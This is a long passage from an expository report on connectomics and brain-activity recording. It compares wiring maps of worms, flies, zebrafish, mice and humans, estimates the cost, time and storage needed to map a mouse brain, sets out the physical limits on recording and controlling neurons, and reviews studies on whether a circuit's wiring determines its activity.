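|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm, 1986 onwards | Whole nervous system | 302 | Thousands | Complete, in about ten animals |
| Fruit fly larva, 2023 | Whole brain | About 3,000 | About 550,000 | Complete |
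| Adult female fly (FlyWire), 2024 | Whole brain | About 140,000 | About 50 million | Complete |
| Adult female fly, June 2026 | Brain and nerve cord | 155,916 | About 100 million | Neurons proofread, some only roughly |
| Adult male fly, September 2026 | Brain and nerve cord | 166,691 | 125 million | Complete |
| Larval zebrafish (Fish1) | Whole brain | 187,053 cell bodies | 30 million | Several circuits |
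| Larval zebrafish (Fish Fire&Wire), 2026 | Whole brain | About 140,000 | Draft | Under way |
| Mouse visual cortex (MICrONS), 2025 | 0.2% | About 120,000 | 523 million | A small fraction |
| Human temporal cortex, 2024 | 0.00007% | About 16,000 | 150 million | 104 neurons |

The first worm map took over ten years and combined images from several animals. Researchers have since mapped worms of both sexes and at five stages of development, which lets them see how much individuals differ.

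Progress on the fly has been much faster. In 2020 a group that included Google and the Janelia Research Campus released a map of half a female brain, with 25,000 neurons. FlyWire, a project in which many laboratories shared the proofreading, completed a map of a whole female brain in 2024. Its 21 million images came from the laboratory of Davi Bock, who now has a $19 million project to make the technology more widely available, according to The Transmitter's *Inside a $19 million effort to expand connectome technology* (2026). Imaging is no longer the slow part of mapping a small brain. Marta Zlatic, who worked on the fly larva, told The Scientist that imaging that used to take her team a year now takes weeks.

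FlyWire covered only the brain. The nerve cord, which is like a spinal cord, had been mapped in other flies, and researchers had matched only a minority of the roughly 3,100 neurons that run between brain and cord from one map to another. The female map of June 2026 includes both parts from one fly, and its makers identified which neurons lead to the muscles of the legs and wings, the digestive tract and other organs. This matters a great deal to anyone who wants to connect a model fly to a simulated body. The Harvard neurobiologist Rachel Wilson, who worked on the map, described the earlier ones as "kind of a brain in a vat" in The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new ‘embodied’ connectome reveals*.

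The male map followed in the journal *Cell* on 3 September. In *Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome*, Berg, Beckett and colleagues (2026) compared it with the female brain to find the wiring that differs between the sexes. In *A connectomics milestone*, Januszewski and Jain (2026), two of the Google researchers involved, call the male map the largest brain map so far by number of neurons. The two 2026 fly maps are not quite complete, because both lack the lamina, the first layer of processing behind the eye, and a small structure that serves the fly's three simple eyes. FlyWire includes both structures. In the female map, the missing part includes about 9,390 neurons, or 6% of the total.

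### Zebrafish

The larval zebrafish is one of the few vertebrates with a brain small enough to map completely with present methods. One of the two main efforts, the Harvard University and Google dataset called Fish1, combines electron microscopy with light microscopy of the same seven-day-old fish. The light images show 26,915 cells with a genetic marker for excitatory neurons and 14,510 with a marker for inhibitory ones, so researchers don't have to guess whether these cells excite or inhibit the cells they connect to. The wiring between most of the cells still needs proofreading.

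The newer dataset is Fish Fire&Wire, from Janelia, Harvard and Google. The researchers recorded activity across the brain of a six-day-old fish while it behaved, then preserved the fish. They have matched the recording to the wiring cell by cell, which no one had previously done for a whole vertebrate brain. The wiring map is still a draft, although Google Research's *Open datasets* calls it "the first complete connectome for a vertebrate". Janelia's *Fish Fire&Wire* explains that annotators are still working through about 35 person-years of proofreading, and that laboratories with early access may not submit papers based on the dataset before December 2027.

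The amount of human work per neuron has hardly changed across these projects, even though the tracing software has improved. FlyWire took 33 person-years, the female brain-and-cord map took 38.6, and the male map took 44, according to MRC LMB's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system*. At 1,800 working hours a year, all three come to between 25 and 29 minutes per neuron. The zebrafish project's 35 person-years for 140,000 neurons would come to 27 minutes. Newer software may have saved time on parts of this work, and a zebrafish neuron may be harder to trace than a fly neuron, but no finished whole-brain map has yet shown large savings.

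### Mice and people

The best maps of mammalian brain wiring cover pieces of cortex about the size of a grain of sand. The MICrONS project mapped a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex, 0.2% of the mouse brain by volume, after recording activity from many of its neurons. A consortium funded by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) now plans to map 10 cubic millimetres of mouse brain, or 2% to 3% of the whole, by electron microscopy (Allen Institute, *Projects launch to map brain connections in mouse and macaque*). The wider programme, BRAIN CONNECTS, aims to map the whole mouse brain at full detail and the whole human brain at a lower resolution (NIH BRAIN Initiative, *How a Cubic Millimeter of Brain Can Change Neuroscience*).

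The fragment of human brain that Shapson-Coe and colleagues published in 2024 has about 57,000 cells, of which 32,000 are glia and 8,000 belong to blood vessels. It contains roughly one in five million of the brain's neurons. People have fully proofread fewer than 1% of the neurons in the fragment.

Many axons in a mammal's brain run for several millimetres or more, so a small block of cortex, unlike a whole fly brain, contains only parts of them. Even if the whole block were proofread, a modeller could see that a neuron receives a synapse from a passing axon but often couldn't tell which cell, or even which part of the brain, the axon came from.

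### Swelling, colouring and X-raying tissue

Expansion microscopy enlarges the tissue so that an ordinary light microscope can show finer detail. Researchers soak the tissue in a polymer like the absorbent material in nappies, which swells and carries the cell's parts outward with it. If it swells 20-fold in each direction, two points 10 nm apart end up 200 nm apart, which is far enough for the microscope to separate them. Light microscopes are cheaper than electron microscopes, and researchers can attach fluorescent labels to chosen proteins to get some of the chemical information that electron microscopy misses.

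The best demonstration so far is LICONN, which Tavakoli and colleagues published in *Nature* in June 2025. It had a resolution of about 20 nm across the image, fine enough to trace all the cells in a small volume of mouse cortex, and it also labelled particular proteins. Other groups have used expansion microscopy to image whole mouse brains far faster than electron microscopes could, but at a lower resolution, and nobody has yet reached that speed with LICONN's level of detail.

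The non-profit E11 Bio is using expansion microscopy to reduce proofreading. Its method, PRISM, involves genetically altering neurons so that each makes a random combination of 18 protein tags. Fluorescent antibodies reveal which tags are present along the whole length of the cell. Two fragments with the same combination probably belong to the same neuron, even if there is a gap between them. *A roadmap to scale connectomics to entire mammalian brains* (Payne, 2024) describes a pilot study in part of a mouse's hippocampus.

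Eighteen tags allow 2^18 = 262,144 combinations. A mouse has 70 million neurons, so on average about 270 of them would share each combination. Eighteen tags are therefore enough to tell neighbouring cells apart, but not to identify an axon that has travelled across the brain. With 33 tags there would be 8.6 billion combinations, and if all were equally likely, fewer than 1% of neurons would share theirs with another. E11 Bio intends to reach billions of combinations eventually. Living cells have to make the tags, so the method would not work on an ordinary donated human brain.

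X-rays can pass through much thicker pieces of tissue than electrons can, so X-ray imaging would require fewer slices to be cut and lined up. Researchers have used it to image whole brains at a resolution that shows individual cells. Separate work has shown individual synapses, at a resolution better than 40 nm, but only under special laboratory conditions. X-ray imaging is the least mature of these methods.

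### Better tracing software

Google's PATHFINDER, released in 2025, is the most important recent advance in tracing. Google trained it on thousands of neurons that people had checked. It tests whether joining two fragments would produce a cell with a realistic shape, and so rejects many errors that people used to have to correct. Schons reports that PATHFINDER reduces human proofreading about 80-fold and can process about 67,200 cubic micrometres of tissue an hour.

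If that is the amount one person can check with the software in an hour, a cubic millimetre would take about 15,000 hours, or eight person-years, and a whole mouse brain about 4,000 person-years. *Scaling up connectomics*, a 2023 report by the British research charity Wellcome on what it would take to map a mouse brain, gives a figure of 100,000 person-years. Google has since improved PATHFINDER by adding synthetic neurons to its training data. *Probe-EM* (2026) describes a smaller advance, a method that cut manual proofreading time by a third.

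### What would a mouse brain cost?

The first worm map cost about $16,500 per neuron in today's money, or roughly $5 million for 302 neurons. Recent zebrafish work costs about $100 per neuron, or $14 million for a brain of 140,000 neurons. At that price, mapping a mouse brain would cost $7 billion, but mouse neurons take far more work.

The Wellcome report estimated $200 to $300 million for imaging a mouse brain and $7 to $21 billion for proofreading it. Payne's version of the estimate adds $800 million for aligning the images and tracing the cells. The table shows how far newer methods could lower these figures. The middle column assumes only that PATHFINDER's 80-fold reduction in proofreading holds for a whole brain. The last column also assumes, as Payne expects, that light microscopy cuts the cost of imaging to a tenth and that more efficient methods cut the cost of tracing to between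 a tenth and a hundredth.

| | Wellcome, 2023 | With 80 times less proofreading | With cheaper imaging and tracing too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imaging | $200–300 million | $200–300 million | $20–30 million |
| Alignment and tracing | $800 million | $800 million | $8–80 million |
| Proofreading | $7–21 billion | $90–260 million | $90–260 million |
| Total | $8–22 billion | $1.1–1.4 billion | $120–370 million |

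The last total is close to Schons's estimate of low hundreds of millions of dollars for a first mouse connectome, though the same essay also gives $100 million. Later maps might cost tens of millions each, because the laboratories would already have the microscopes.

The middle column seems fairly plausible, but the last one is much more speculative. Payne works for E11 Bio, which is trying to raise money for this approach, and nobody has shown these savings on even 1% of a mouse brain. The starting point may also be too low. Wellcome's 100,000 person-years works out to about two and a half hours per neuron, while Schons gives 40 hours or more for a mouse neuron today. Schons puts the current cost of proofreading a rodent neuron at about $1,000, or $70 billion for a whole mouse brain. Even after an 80-fold reduction, that would be nearly $900 million.

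The imaging estimate also depends on faster microscopes. Imaging the male fly took seven microscope-years, and a mouse brain has roughly 10,000 times the volume of a fly's, so at the same rate it would take about 70,000 microscope-years. Wellcome assumed 20 electron microscopes running for about five years, or 100 microscope-years, which would require imaging about 700 times faster. Some newer machines scan with many beams at once, but that is a very large improvement to count on.

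### Exabytes and zettabytes

Storing the images is a serious problem at this scale. A cubic millimetre contains 10^15 cubes measuring 10 nm on a side. At one byte per cube, that is a petabyte (a million gigabytes), roughly in line with the 1.4 petabytes for the human fragment. A mouse brain of about 500 cubic millimetres would then take 500 petabytes, which is Wellcome's figure. Zanichelli and colleagues give 1 exabyte (1,000 petabytes) for a mouse and 2 to 2.8 zettabytes (1 zettabyte is 1,000 exabytes) for a human. Their figures are consistent with two bytes per cube and a human brain volume of 1 to 1.4 litres.

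Payne reports that storing the raw images of one mouse brain in the cloud would cost more than $1 billion, several times the total in the last column of the table. Recent AI compression methods have reduced storage by up to 128 times, which would bring a mouse brain down to about 8 petabytes and a human brain to between 16 and 22 exabytes. Researchers could instead trace the cells as the images arrive and then discard the images, but then they couldn't go back to correct an error or look for a structure that nobody had thought to record.

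The finished wiring diagram is tiny in comparison. At 20 bytes per connection, which is enough to identify two cells and a position, the male fly's 125 million connections would take up 2.5 gigabytes and fit on a phone.

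## How much of a brain's activity can be recorded?

Researchers have recorded about half of a worm's neurons at once, most of a young zebrafish's and about 1% of a mouse's. Zanichelli and colleagues found in 2025 that nobody had recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at single-cell resolution, even with methods too slow to pick out individual spikes.

Modellers need recordings from a living brain as well as a wiring map of a dead one. They can use some of the recordings to adjust the parameters missing from the map until the model's neurons fire as the recorded ones did, and hold back the rest to test the model. This works best when the wiring and the activity come from the same animal. The MICrONS team, for example, recorded about 75,000 excitatory neurons in a mouse's visual cortex for nearly 20 hours over six days, then mapped the same tissue.

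### Ways to record

The table gives typical figures, mostly from Zanichelli and colleagues.

| Method | What one recording covers | Samples per second | Duration | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EEG | Millions of neurons blurred together | 250 to over 1,000 | Hours to days | Electrodes on the scalp |
| fMRI | Whole brain, tens of thousands of neurons per cubic millimetre | About 0.1 in effect | About an hour | Lying still in a scanner |
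| Patch clamp | One neuron or a few | Over 10,000 | Minutes to hours | A glass pipette sealed to the cell |
| Electrode arrays | Up to a few thousand neurons | 10,000 to 50,000 | Minutes to years | Electrodes inside the brain |
| Calcium imaging | Up to a million neurons | 1 to 30 | Hours, repeatable for months | Genetic modification, and in mice a window in the skull |
| Voltage imaging | Hundreds of neurons in mice, up to 33,000 in zebrafish | 200 to 400 | Usually minutes | The same as calcium imaging |

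EEG (electroencephalography) and fMRI (functional magnetic resonance imaging) are safe for people, but neither can show what a single neuron is doing. fMRI measures blood oxygen, which takes about ten seconds to rise and fall after neurons become active, so when someone is listening to speech, more than 20 words can affect one image. Such data can help train models that predict activity in whole brain regions, but they can't supply the parameters of a cell.

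Electrodes detect spikes directly. The best-known modern type is Neuropixels, a thin silicon needle with hundreds of recording sites along its length. Each site picks up spikes from several neurons, and software tells the neurons apart by the shapes of their spikes, which is called spike sorting. Scientists have used Neuropixels in animals including fish, reptiles, rodents and primates, according to the University of Washington's *Probe powerfully records neural circuits during behavior*.

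In calcium imaging, researchers genetically alter neurons to make a protein that glows when the cell is active and calcium enters it. The glow lags behind the spikes. One common version of the protein, GCaMP7f, takes about 60 ms to reach half its brightness and 150 ms to fade by half. If a neuron fires 20 times a second, the next spike arrives after 50 ms, before the glow from the last one has reached half its brightness. A newer version, jGCaMP8f, rises in 2 to 7 ms and fades by half in about 40 ms, but this helps only if the microscope returns to the cell often enough.

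Voltage imaging uses proteins or dyes that respond to the membrane potential itself, so it can show single spikes and the smaller voltage changes between them. The signal is weak because a 100 mV change alters the indicator's brightness by only 2% to 50%, whereas calcium signals can exceed 1,000%, and because the indicator sits only in the thin membrane instead of filling the cell. Researchers compensate by using more light, which damages the tissue and usually limits a session to minutes.

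None of these methods shows which neuromodulators are present. To detect a neuromodulator, researchers insert a fluorescent protein into its natural receptor. The modified receptor lights up when the chemical binds but no longer triggers its usual reactions in the cell. Such sensors exist for about 12 to 15 neuromodulators and neuropeptides. The mouse brain contains 500 to 850 peptides, roughly half of them classical neuropeptides, so researchers still can't observe most of its chemical signalling.

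### Speed against coverage

Most microscopes that image deep tissue scan a laser from point to point, so adding neurons leaves less time for each. Light beads microscopy reduces the problem by splitting each laser pulse into 30 weaker ones, which reach different depths at slightly different times. According to *Neurophotonic tools for microscopic measurements and manipulation*, its remaining limits are how much radiation tissue can tolerate and how long fluorescence takes to fade. Researchers still have to choose between recording more neurons and recording them more often. In mouse cortex, the technique can record more than 200,000 neurons about five times a second, or about a million twice a second, according to Neuroscience News' *New Microscopy Technique Reveals Activity of One Million Neurons*.

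If the microscope takes two images a second, a neuron could fire ten times between images and would only look brighter. Neuropixels probes record the time of each spike to within a millisecond, but from a few thousand neurons at most. Voltage imaging in mice has tracked just over 300 spiking neurons at 400 images a second for more than 20 minutes.

Marblestone, Zamft and colleagues (2013), in *Physical Principles for Scalable Neural Recording*, calculated that a complete recording of a mouse brain would need 7.5 × 10^10 samples a second, assuming 75 million neurons each sampled 1,000 times a second. The million-neuron recording collects 2 × 10^6 samples a second, or about one in 37,500 of those needed.

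Newer microscopes have mainly improved recording depth. The system in *FACED 2.0 enables large-scale voltage and calcium imaging in vivo* recorded calcium activity from 14,005 neurons through the full depth of a mouse's visual cortex, at just under three images a second. *Optimized two-photon microscopy enables voltage imaging at multiple depths* (Makin, August 2026) describes a system that images voltage over wider and deeper areas than before. It can also record from two layers of cortex at once, and these recordings showed that neurons in layer 4 respond to a touch on the whiskers before those in layers 2 and 3. This helps trace how signals move through the cortex, but recording a whole mouse brain is still not feasible.

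Most large recordings also require the animal's head to be still, which rules out much of its natural behaviour. A mouse can move around with a microscope weighing less than 3 grams on its head, but this microscope records only about 1,000 neurons at a time.

### The record for each animal

| Animal | Neurons | Most recorded at once | Images per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | 302 | About 150 (50%) | 1.7 |
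| Larval zebrafish, calcium | About 100,000 | About 80,000 (80%) | 1 |
| Larval zebrafish, voltage | About 100,000 | 25,000 to 33,000 (25% to 33%) | Over 200 |
| Adult fruit fly | About 140,000 | Cells in the upper third of the brain | 8 to 12 |
| Mouse | About 70 million | About 1 million (1%) | 2 |

The worm figure comes from Atanas and colleagues, who imaged neurons in the heads of about 60 freely moving worms for 16 minutes each. The low image rate matters less for worms than for other animals, because only a few of a worm's neurons seem to produce spikes.

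The zebrafish figure assumes a brain of about 100,000 neurons. If the Fish Fire&Wire count of about 140,000 is typical, 80,000 neurons would be only 57% of the brain. The voltage recording is the closest anyone has come to following single spikes across a vertebrate brain, but the data came from one fish.

Fruit fly brains are harder to image than their size suggests because the air-filled tubes that supply them with oxygen scatter and distort light. Gauthey and colleagues removed the tubes and imaged the whole brain 28 times a second, but each point in their images was about 10 micrometres deep. A typical cell body in the central brain is only 2 to 6 micrometres across, so neighbouring cells blurred together.

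The million neurons recorded in mice all lie near the surface of the cortex. Electrodes can reach the rest of the brain, and Science Media Centre Spain (2025) described a map of more than half a million neurons in 279 brain areas, recorded while mice made decisions. But the map combines recordings from many mice. An earlier release of the data came from 547 probe insertions in 115 mice. The map therefore shows which areas take part in a decision, but not how half a million neurons in one animal affect each other.

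Zanichelli and colleagues found that even the longest of these recordings cover less than a hundredth of the animal's life. A model fitted to them would be based on little evidence about slow changes such as learning or ageing.

### Physical limits in a mammal

Light can't reach most of a mammal's brain without scattering. Visible and near-infrared light travels only about 25 to 200 micrometres through brain tissue before it scatters. Two-photon microscopes partly avoid this by using infrared light, which penetrates further. The fluorescent indicator glows only where two photons arrive almost simultaneously, which happens only at the laser's focus, so any light it gives off must have come from there, even if it scattered on the way out. This works down to about 0.6 to 0.8 mm in mouse cortex, and using three photons extends it to 1 to 1.3 mm, but most of the mouse brain is deeper than that.

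Even if light could reach every neuron, it would overheat the brain. Marblestone and colleagues estimated that a mouse brain can absorb about 40 milliwatts before it warms by 2°C, roughly the most that tissue can stand for hours. A two-photon microscope has to send each neuron at least one pulse per image, and a pulse carries about 0.1 billionths of a joule. For 10^8 neurons (their round number) and 1,000 images a second:

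10^8 × 1,000 × 10^-10 joules = 10 joules per second, or 10 watts

The required 10 watts is 250 times the limit, and at least 16 times the power the mouse's entire body uses. Marblestone and colleagues point out that the limit is probably too strict, because their calculation ignores cooling through the brain's surface. The FACED 2.0 recording used 140 milliwatts of laser power, though some of that light may not have turned into heat in the brain. Even a limit several times higher would be far below 10 watts. Much brighter indicators might reduce the required power to about 100 milliwatts, and proteins that produce their own light would need no laser at all.

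Electrodes avoid both problems but have a short range. A spike's voltage falls by nearly two thirds with every 28 micrometres from the cell, and beyond about 130 micrometres the electrode's noise hides it. A sphere of that radius in mouse cortex holds about 800 neurons. If software could tell them all apart, about 130,000 electrodes would cover the mouse brain. An optimistic estimate is that software can separate ten neurons per electrode, which raises the number of electrodes needed to about 7.5 million. Recording from that many would take nearly 20,000 Neuropixels probes, each recording from 384 sites at once.

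So many wires would also push tissue aside. Marblestone and colleagues assumed, as a first guess, that a brain can safely lose 1% of its volume to electrodes. Each of the 7.5 million wires would then have to be about 0.4 micrometres thick. Manufacturers can already make structures that fine, so Marblestone and colleagues doubted that volume alone would rule out the approach. Inserting millions of separate wires without cutting blood vessels or long axons is a harder problem that nobody has solved.

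Scientists disagree about whether these limits are permanent. *Multiregion neuronal activity*, a 2022 review, cites theoretical work suggesting that arrays of advanced probes might someday record a large fraction of a rodent or primate brain. Zanichelli and colleagues expect complete single-neuron recordings of a human brain to remain permanently out of reach. "Permanently" seems too strong, because their conclusion rests partly on the properties of present indicators and electrodes. But no existing method comes close to a complete recording even in a mouse, and a human brain has about 3,000 times the volume of a mouse's.

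### Recording from people

In people, ethical limits restrict recording well before physical limits do. Calcium and voltage imaging of single neurons would usually require genetically altering a healthy person's brain and opening the skull. Recordings of single human neurons therefore come from electrodes, mostly in patients who are already having brain surgery or who have joined trials of implants for paralysis.

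In one study, surgeons placed Neuropixels probes in eight patients during operations and recorded 596 neurons in total. A single insertion captured up to about 100 neurons, roughly one in a billion of the brain's neurons, and a recording usually lasted 10 to 20 minutes. The brain also moves with every heartbeat and breath, which makes neurons harder to follow.

Small samples can still be informative. Recordings from 685 neurons in a region that processes speech showed that individual cells respond to particular consonants, vowels or changes in pitch. But patients' medical needs largely determine where the electrodes go, and their brains may differ from healthy ones.

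Implants allow much longer recordings. Neuralink's device has 1,024 electrodes on 64 flexible threads. By 2025, its first three users, all paralysed, had used it for a total of more than 4,900 hours. In one user, some threads pulled back after surgery. The device records only from the small area around its threads, so even years of data would leave nearly all of the brain unobserved.

### Switching neurons on and off

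Recordings alone can't show that one neuron drives another, since both might be responding to a third. Researchers can test this by activating or silencing the first neuron and watching the second. The main tool is optogenetics, in which they genetically add light-sensitive channels or pumps to chosen neurons. Light then makes those neurons fire or stops them from firing, with millisecond precision.

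How precisely researchers can choose the neurons depends on the animal:

- In worms, Randi and colleagues activated neurons one after another while imaging the rest of the head, and measured how signals travelled between 23,433 pairs.
- In fruit flies, genetic tools can often target a single cell type, and red light reaches the brain through the intact outer shell.
- In larval zebrafish, most experiments target regions, because controlling single neurons is still unreliable.
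- In mice, shaped two-photon light can activate individual cells near the surface.

A new probe, Neuropixels Opto, can activate or silence cells deep in the mouse brain while it records. It controls the cells with 28 light emitters, according to the Allen Institute's *Neuropixels Opto sheds new light into deepest regions of the brain*, and has roughly 1,000 recording sites, according to Neuroscience News' *Neuropixels Opto Probe Rewrites Brain Data*. With so few emitters, it can test the effects of particular groups of cells but not of every neuron in a region.

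Testing every pair of neurons quickly becomes impractical as brains get larger. A fly's 140,000 neurons form about 2 × 10^10 ordered pairs. Pospisil and colleagues proposed using the wiring map to test only the pairs connected by a synapse, which are about 0.01% of the total, or roughly two million. This assumes that neurons without a synapse between them have little direct effect on each other, so it could miss the effects of chemicals that drift between cells.

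Optogenetics requires altering neurons' genes and delivering light deep into the tissue, so researchers can't use it to map circuits in the living human brain. Doctors can stimulate the brain with magnetic pulses or implanted electrodes, but both affect large groups of cells. Researchers can control single human neurons only in slices of tissue removed during surgery, where the neurons have lost most of their usual connections.

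### Why activity is harder to map than structure

A preserved brain doesn't change while people study it, so researchers with enough microscopes and proofreaders could map the wiring of a larger brain by the same methods. But they have to record activity as it happens. A brain never repeats a moment exactly, so recording one region on Monday and another on Tuesday can't show how the two interacted on either day. Adding microscopes doesn't help if their combined light would overheat the tissue. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore expect complete wiring maps of mammal brains long before complete recordings of their activity.

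They hope the combined measurements they recommend in small animals will show how a neuron's structure predicts what it does. Modellers could then estimate the missing activity in a mouse or human brain from its preserved tissue. This will work only if structure contains enough information to make that prediction and the same rules hold in much larger brains.

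## Does the wiring determine what a circuit does?

A circuit's wiring usually doesn't fully determine its activity, but it narrows the possibilities so much that a few extra facts can determine much of it. Wiring here means which neurons connect to which, how many synapses each connection has, and whether it excites or inhibits. How much activity researchers can calculate from wiring matters because they can map much larger brains than they can record.

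Neuroscientists have argued for years about whether wiring determines what a circuit does. The Transmitter's *Connectomics 2.0* describes a 2012 debate at Columbia University in which Sebastian Seung argued that a connectome could give insight into how a brain perceives and remembers. J. Anthony Movshon replied that even with a complete map, nobody would understand how the brain turns electrical signals into thought and behaviour.

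### Two circuits, one recording

Suppose neuron C receives signals from neurons A and B. Each spike from A raises C's voltage by 3 mV, and each spike from B raises it by 1 mV. If A and B always fire together, C's voltage rises by 4 mV every time. It would also rise by 4 mV if A contributed 1 mV and B contributed 3, or if the two contributed any other pair of values that adds up to 4. A longer recording wouldn't distinguish these circuits, because every new spike repeats the same information. But if an experimenter activates A alone, C's voltage rises by 3 mV in the original circuit and by 1 mV in the circuit where the two values are swapped.

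A wiring map would help, but it wouldn't settle the weights. If it showed three synapses from A and one from B, the natural guess would be weights of 3 and 1. But the weights could be 1 and 3 if B's synapse were nine times as strong as each of A's. That isn't absurd, since the spines that Bartol and colleagues measured in a tiny block of rat brain differed up to 60-fold in volume.

Neuroscientists use the term degeneracy for cases like this, in which different sets of parameters produce the same activity. Degeneracy depends on both the circuit and the experiment. If A sometimes fired without B, an ordinary recording would be enough to find both weights.

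### Twenty million versions of a lobster's rhythm

The best-known study of degeneracy examined the pyloric circuit, which produces one of the stomach rhythms of lobsters and crabs. Its neurons fire in bursts, in a fixed order that repeats about every 1.5 seconds. Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) reduced the circuit to three model neurons and seven synapses. They made five or six versions of each neuron, with different amounts of each ion channel, and gave each synapse five or six possible strengths, from zero to very strong. This gave 150 combinations of neurons and 135,000 combinations of synapses, and they simulated all 20,250,000 resulting circuits.

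| Requirement | Circuits that met it | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All three neurons burst regularly in the right order | 4,047,375 | 20% |
| 15 features of the rhythm also fall within the range seen in 99 real lobsters | 452,516 | 2.2% |

The 452,516 realistic circuits had very little in common. All 150 combinations of neurons appeared among them, and six of the seven synapses took every strength tested, including zero. The seventh had to be weak, as it is in real animals. Prinz and colleagues then looked for circuits that matched a particular rhythm to within 10% on all 15 features. They found 534 matches for a fast rhythm, 633 for a medium one and 207 for a slow one. Even within these groups, most synapses varied over the full range.

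The opposite result is more worrying for building a model from a connectome. Some circuits had the same synaptic strengths but different neurons, and they behaved very differently. One produced a normal-looking rhythm, another produced the bursts in the wrong order, and in a third, two of the neurons were silent while the other fired continuously. Even a perfect map, including the exact strength of every synapse, would not have shown which circuits worked.

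A later study of the same circuit, *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances*, used 100 sets of parameters that gave similar rhythms. The rhythm tolerated changes to the synapses better than changes to the neurons' own ion channels. Electron microscope images don't show these channels.

The parameters still matter. Nearly 98% of the circuits failed to produce a realistic rhythm, so the values have to fit together even if no single value is essential. A real pyloric circuit also has to work under many different neuromodulators, and Prinz and colleagues point out that this requirement might rule out some of the successful combinations.

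Degeneracy may even help someone who wants a generic model, because many sets of parameters would be good enough. It is a bigger problem for predicting how a circuit will respond to something new, such as a drug. Two circuits with the same rhythm may depend on different ion channels, so a drug that blocks one of those channels could stop one rhythm and not the other.

Models of mammalian circuits have the same problem. *Deep-learning-assisted simulation of a cortical circuit* compares models with and without a requirement that synaptic weights follow a distribution measured in real tissue. Both kinds matched recorded activity about equally well, with similarity scores of 0.73 and 0.70 for peak firing rates. But they had different rules for which cells connected strongly to which, so the recordings alone couldn't show which rules were right.

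Cori Bargmann and Eve Marder reviewed what is needed besides a wiring diagram in *From the connectome to brain function* (2013). They emphasised how individual neurons respond over time, how neuromodulators change those responses, and how parallel circuits give signals more than one route. Marder told The Transmitter that maps without gap junctions, which connect cells electrically, miss many of these routes, because some pairs of cells have both chemical and electrical connections. She thinks building simulations from today's maps is a reasonable start, but "just not going to be the end".

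### What a few recordings add

If a circuit's wiring leaves open several possibilities for what it does, recording some of its neurons may be enough to choose between them. Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025), in *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, tested this with pairs of artificial networks. The "teacher" network stood in for a real brain. The "student" had the same wiring but different single-neuron parameters, such as each neuron's gain (how strongly it responds to input) and bias (how active it is without input). Beiran and Litwin-Kumar adjusted the student's parameters until it matched the activity of a few of the teacher's neurons, then checked whether it also predicted the activity of the rest.

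Two circuits with the same wiring can behave differently if their neurons have different gains. Suppose two neurons excite each other with a weight of 2, and at each time step a neuron's activity equals its gain times the weight times the other neuron's previous activity. If both gains are 0.4, activity is multiplied by 0.8 at each step and dies out, falling to about a tenth of its starting level after ten steps. If both gains are 0.6, activity is multiplied by 1.2 at each step and keeps growing, reaching about six times its starting level after ten steps. If the two neurons are known to have the same gain, recording either one for a few steps reveals that gain, and the other neuron's activity can then be calculated from the gain and the wiring.

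Beiran and Litwin-Kumar found the same thing in larger networks, including two based on the connectomes of fly circuits, one that controls movement in the larva and one that tracks which way an adult fly is facing. Given recordings from a small number of neurons, the student networks predicted the activity of the unrecorded ones far better than chance, but they failed to do so without the connectome.

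The number of recordings needed depended on the dimensionality of the activity, not on the size of the network. Dimensionality is roughly the number of independent patterns needed to describe all the neurons' activity. If a thousand neurons mostly follow three shared signals, the dimensionality is about three, and a small sample may reveal all three. The theory can also identify which neurons would be most informative to record.

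This is encouraging for large brains, where recording every neuron isn't feasible. But the student networks had an accurate copy of the teacher's wiring. Real wiring maps contain errors and leave out gap junctions and neuromodulators, so modeling a real brain would probably take more recordings than modeling these networks did.

### A task instead of recordings

Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues predicted the activity of real neurons without fitting their model to any recordings (*Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, 2024). They modelled the parts of the fly's brain that detect motion, with 45,669 neurons of 64 types and about 1.5 million connections. The wiring came from electron microscopy, and data on neurotransmitters and receptors showed which connections excite and which inhibit.

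A network of this size could have had more than a million unknown connection strengths. Lappalainen and colleagues reduced the unknowns to 734 by assuming that neurons of the same type are alike. Each type has one resting potential and one time constant. A connection's strength is its number of synapses multiplied by a value shared by all connections between the same two types. Ten synapses from one type to another are therefore twice as strong as five.

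To find the 734 values, the researchers trained the model to work out how things were moving in video clips. A second, smaller network read the answer from the model's activity. This network received the activity from only one moment at a time, so it couldn't detect motion by itself, and the fly model had to do so. Because training can produce different values each time, the researchers trained 50 versions of the model and compared the ten best with the results of 26 earlier studies of living flies.

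Researchers already knew whether 32 of the cell types respond more to light or to dark, and the ten models' typical response was correct for all 32. The best single model was correct for 30. The models also correctly predicted that the T4 family of neurons detects moving bright edges, that the T5 family detects moving dark edges, and that the cells feeding into them don't detect motion.

Lappalainen and colleagues then removed parts of the information to find out which parts mattered.

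| What the model included | Light or dark preference | Sensitivity to direction | Preferred direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cell-to-cell wiring, synapse counts, signs and training | Accurate | Accurate | Accurate |
| The same without synapse counts | Accurate | Accurate | Poor |
| The same with random parameters and no training | Accurate | Poor | Poor |
| Only which cell types connect, with training | Poor | Poor | Poor |

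Some of the activity followed from the wiring and signs alone. A neuron's preference for light or dark needed no training, probably because it depends largely on how many inhibitory steps lie between the neuron and the eye. Detecting direction was harder because it requires signals to arrive at the right times, which depends on the neurons' own properties.

The task still did not fully determine the models' behaviour. The 50 versions fell into three groups according to the behaviour of one kind of T4 neuron, which prefers upward motion in real flies. It preferred upward motion in one group, downward motion in another, and neither in the third. The upward group did best at the task, but its average error was only 0.4% lower than the downward group's (5.297 against 5.316). A single measurement of that neuron in a living fly would identify the correct group, and would also correctly settle the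 behaviour of two other cell types that feed into it. Beiran and Litwin-Kumar described this effect.

Some researchers doubt that models like this are accurate in detail. Timothy Currier and Thomas Clandinin of Stanford University recorded from many cell types in the fly's visual system and compared the results with predictions based on connectomes. The Transmitter reports that the predictions were often right about light and dark but less reliable about other properties. For example, many of the models assumed that larger neurons respond to larger areas of the visual field, but the recordings didn't show that. Cell types with similar connections didn't necessarily respond alike either. Clandinin compares connectome-based simulations to a pointillist painting, which gives a good overall picture but shouldn't be examined dot by dot.

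*A frozen rate operator from the complete larval connectome* (2026), which models the fly larva's brain, suggests a similar division, in which the number and strength of each neuron's connections govern the rough size of the response, while the exact wiring governs where inputs go.

### When is wiring enough?

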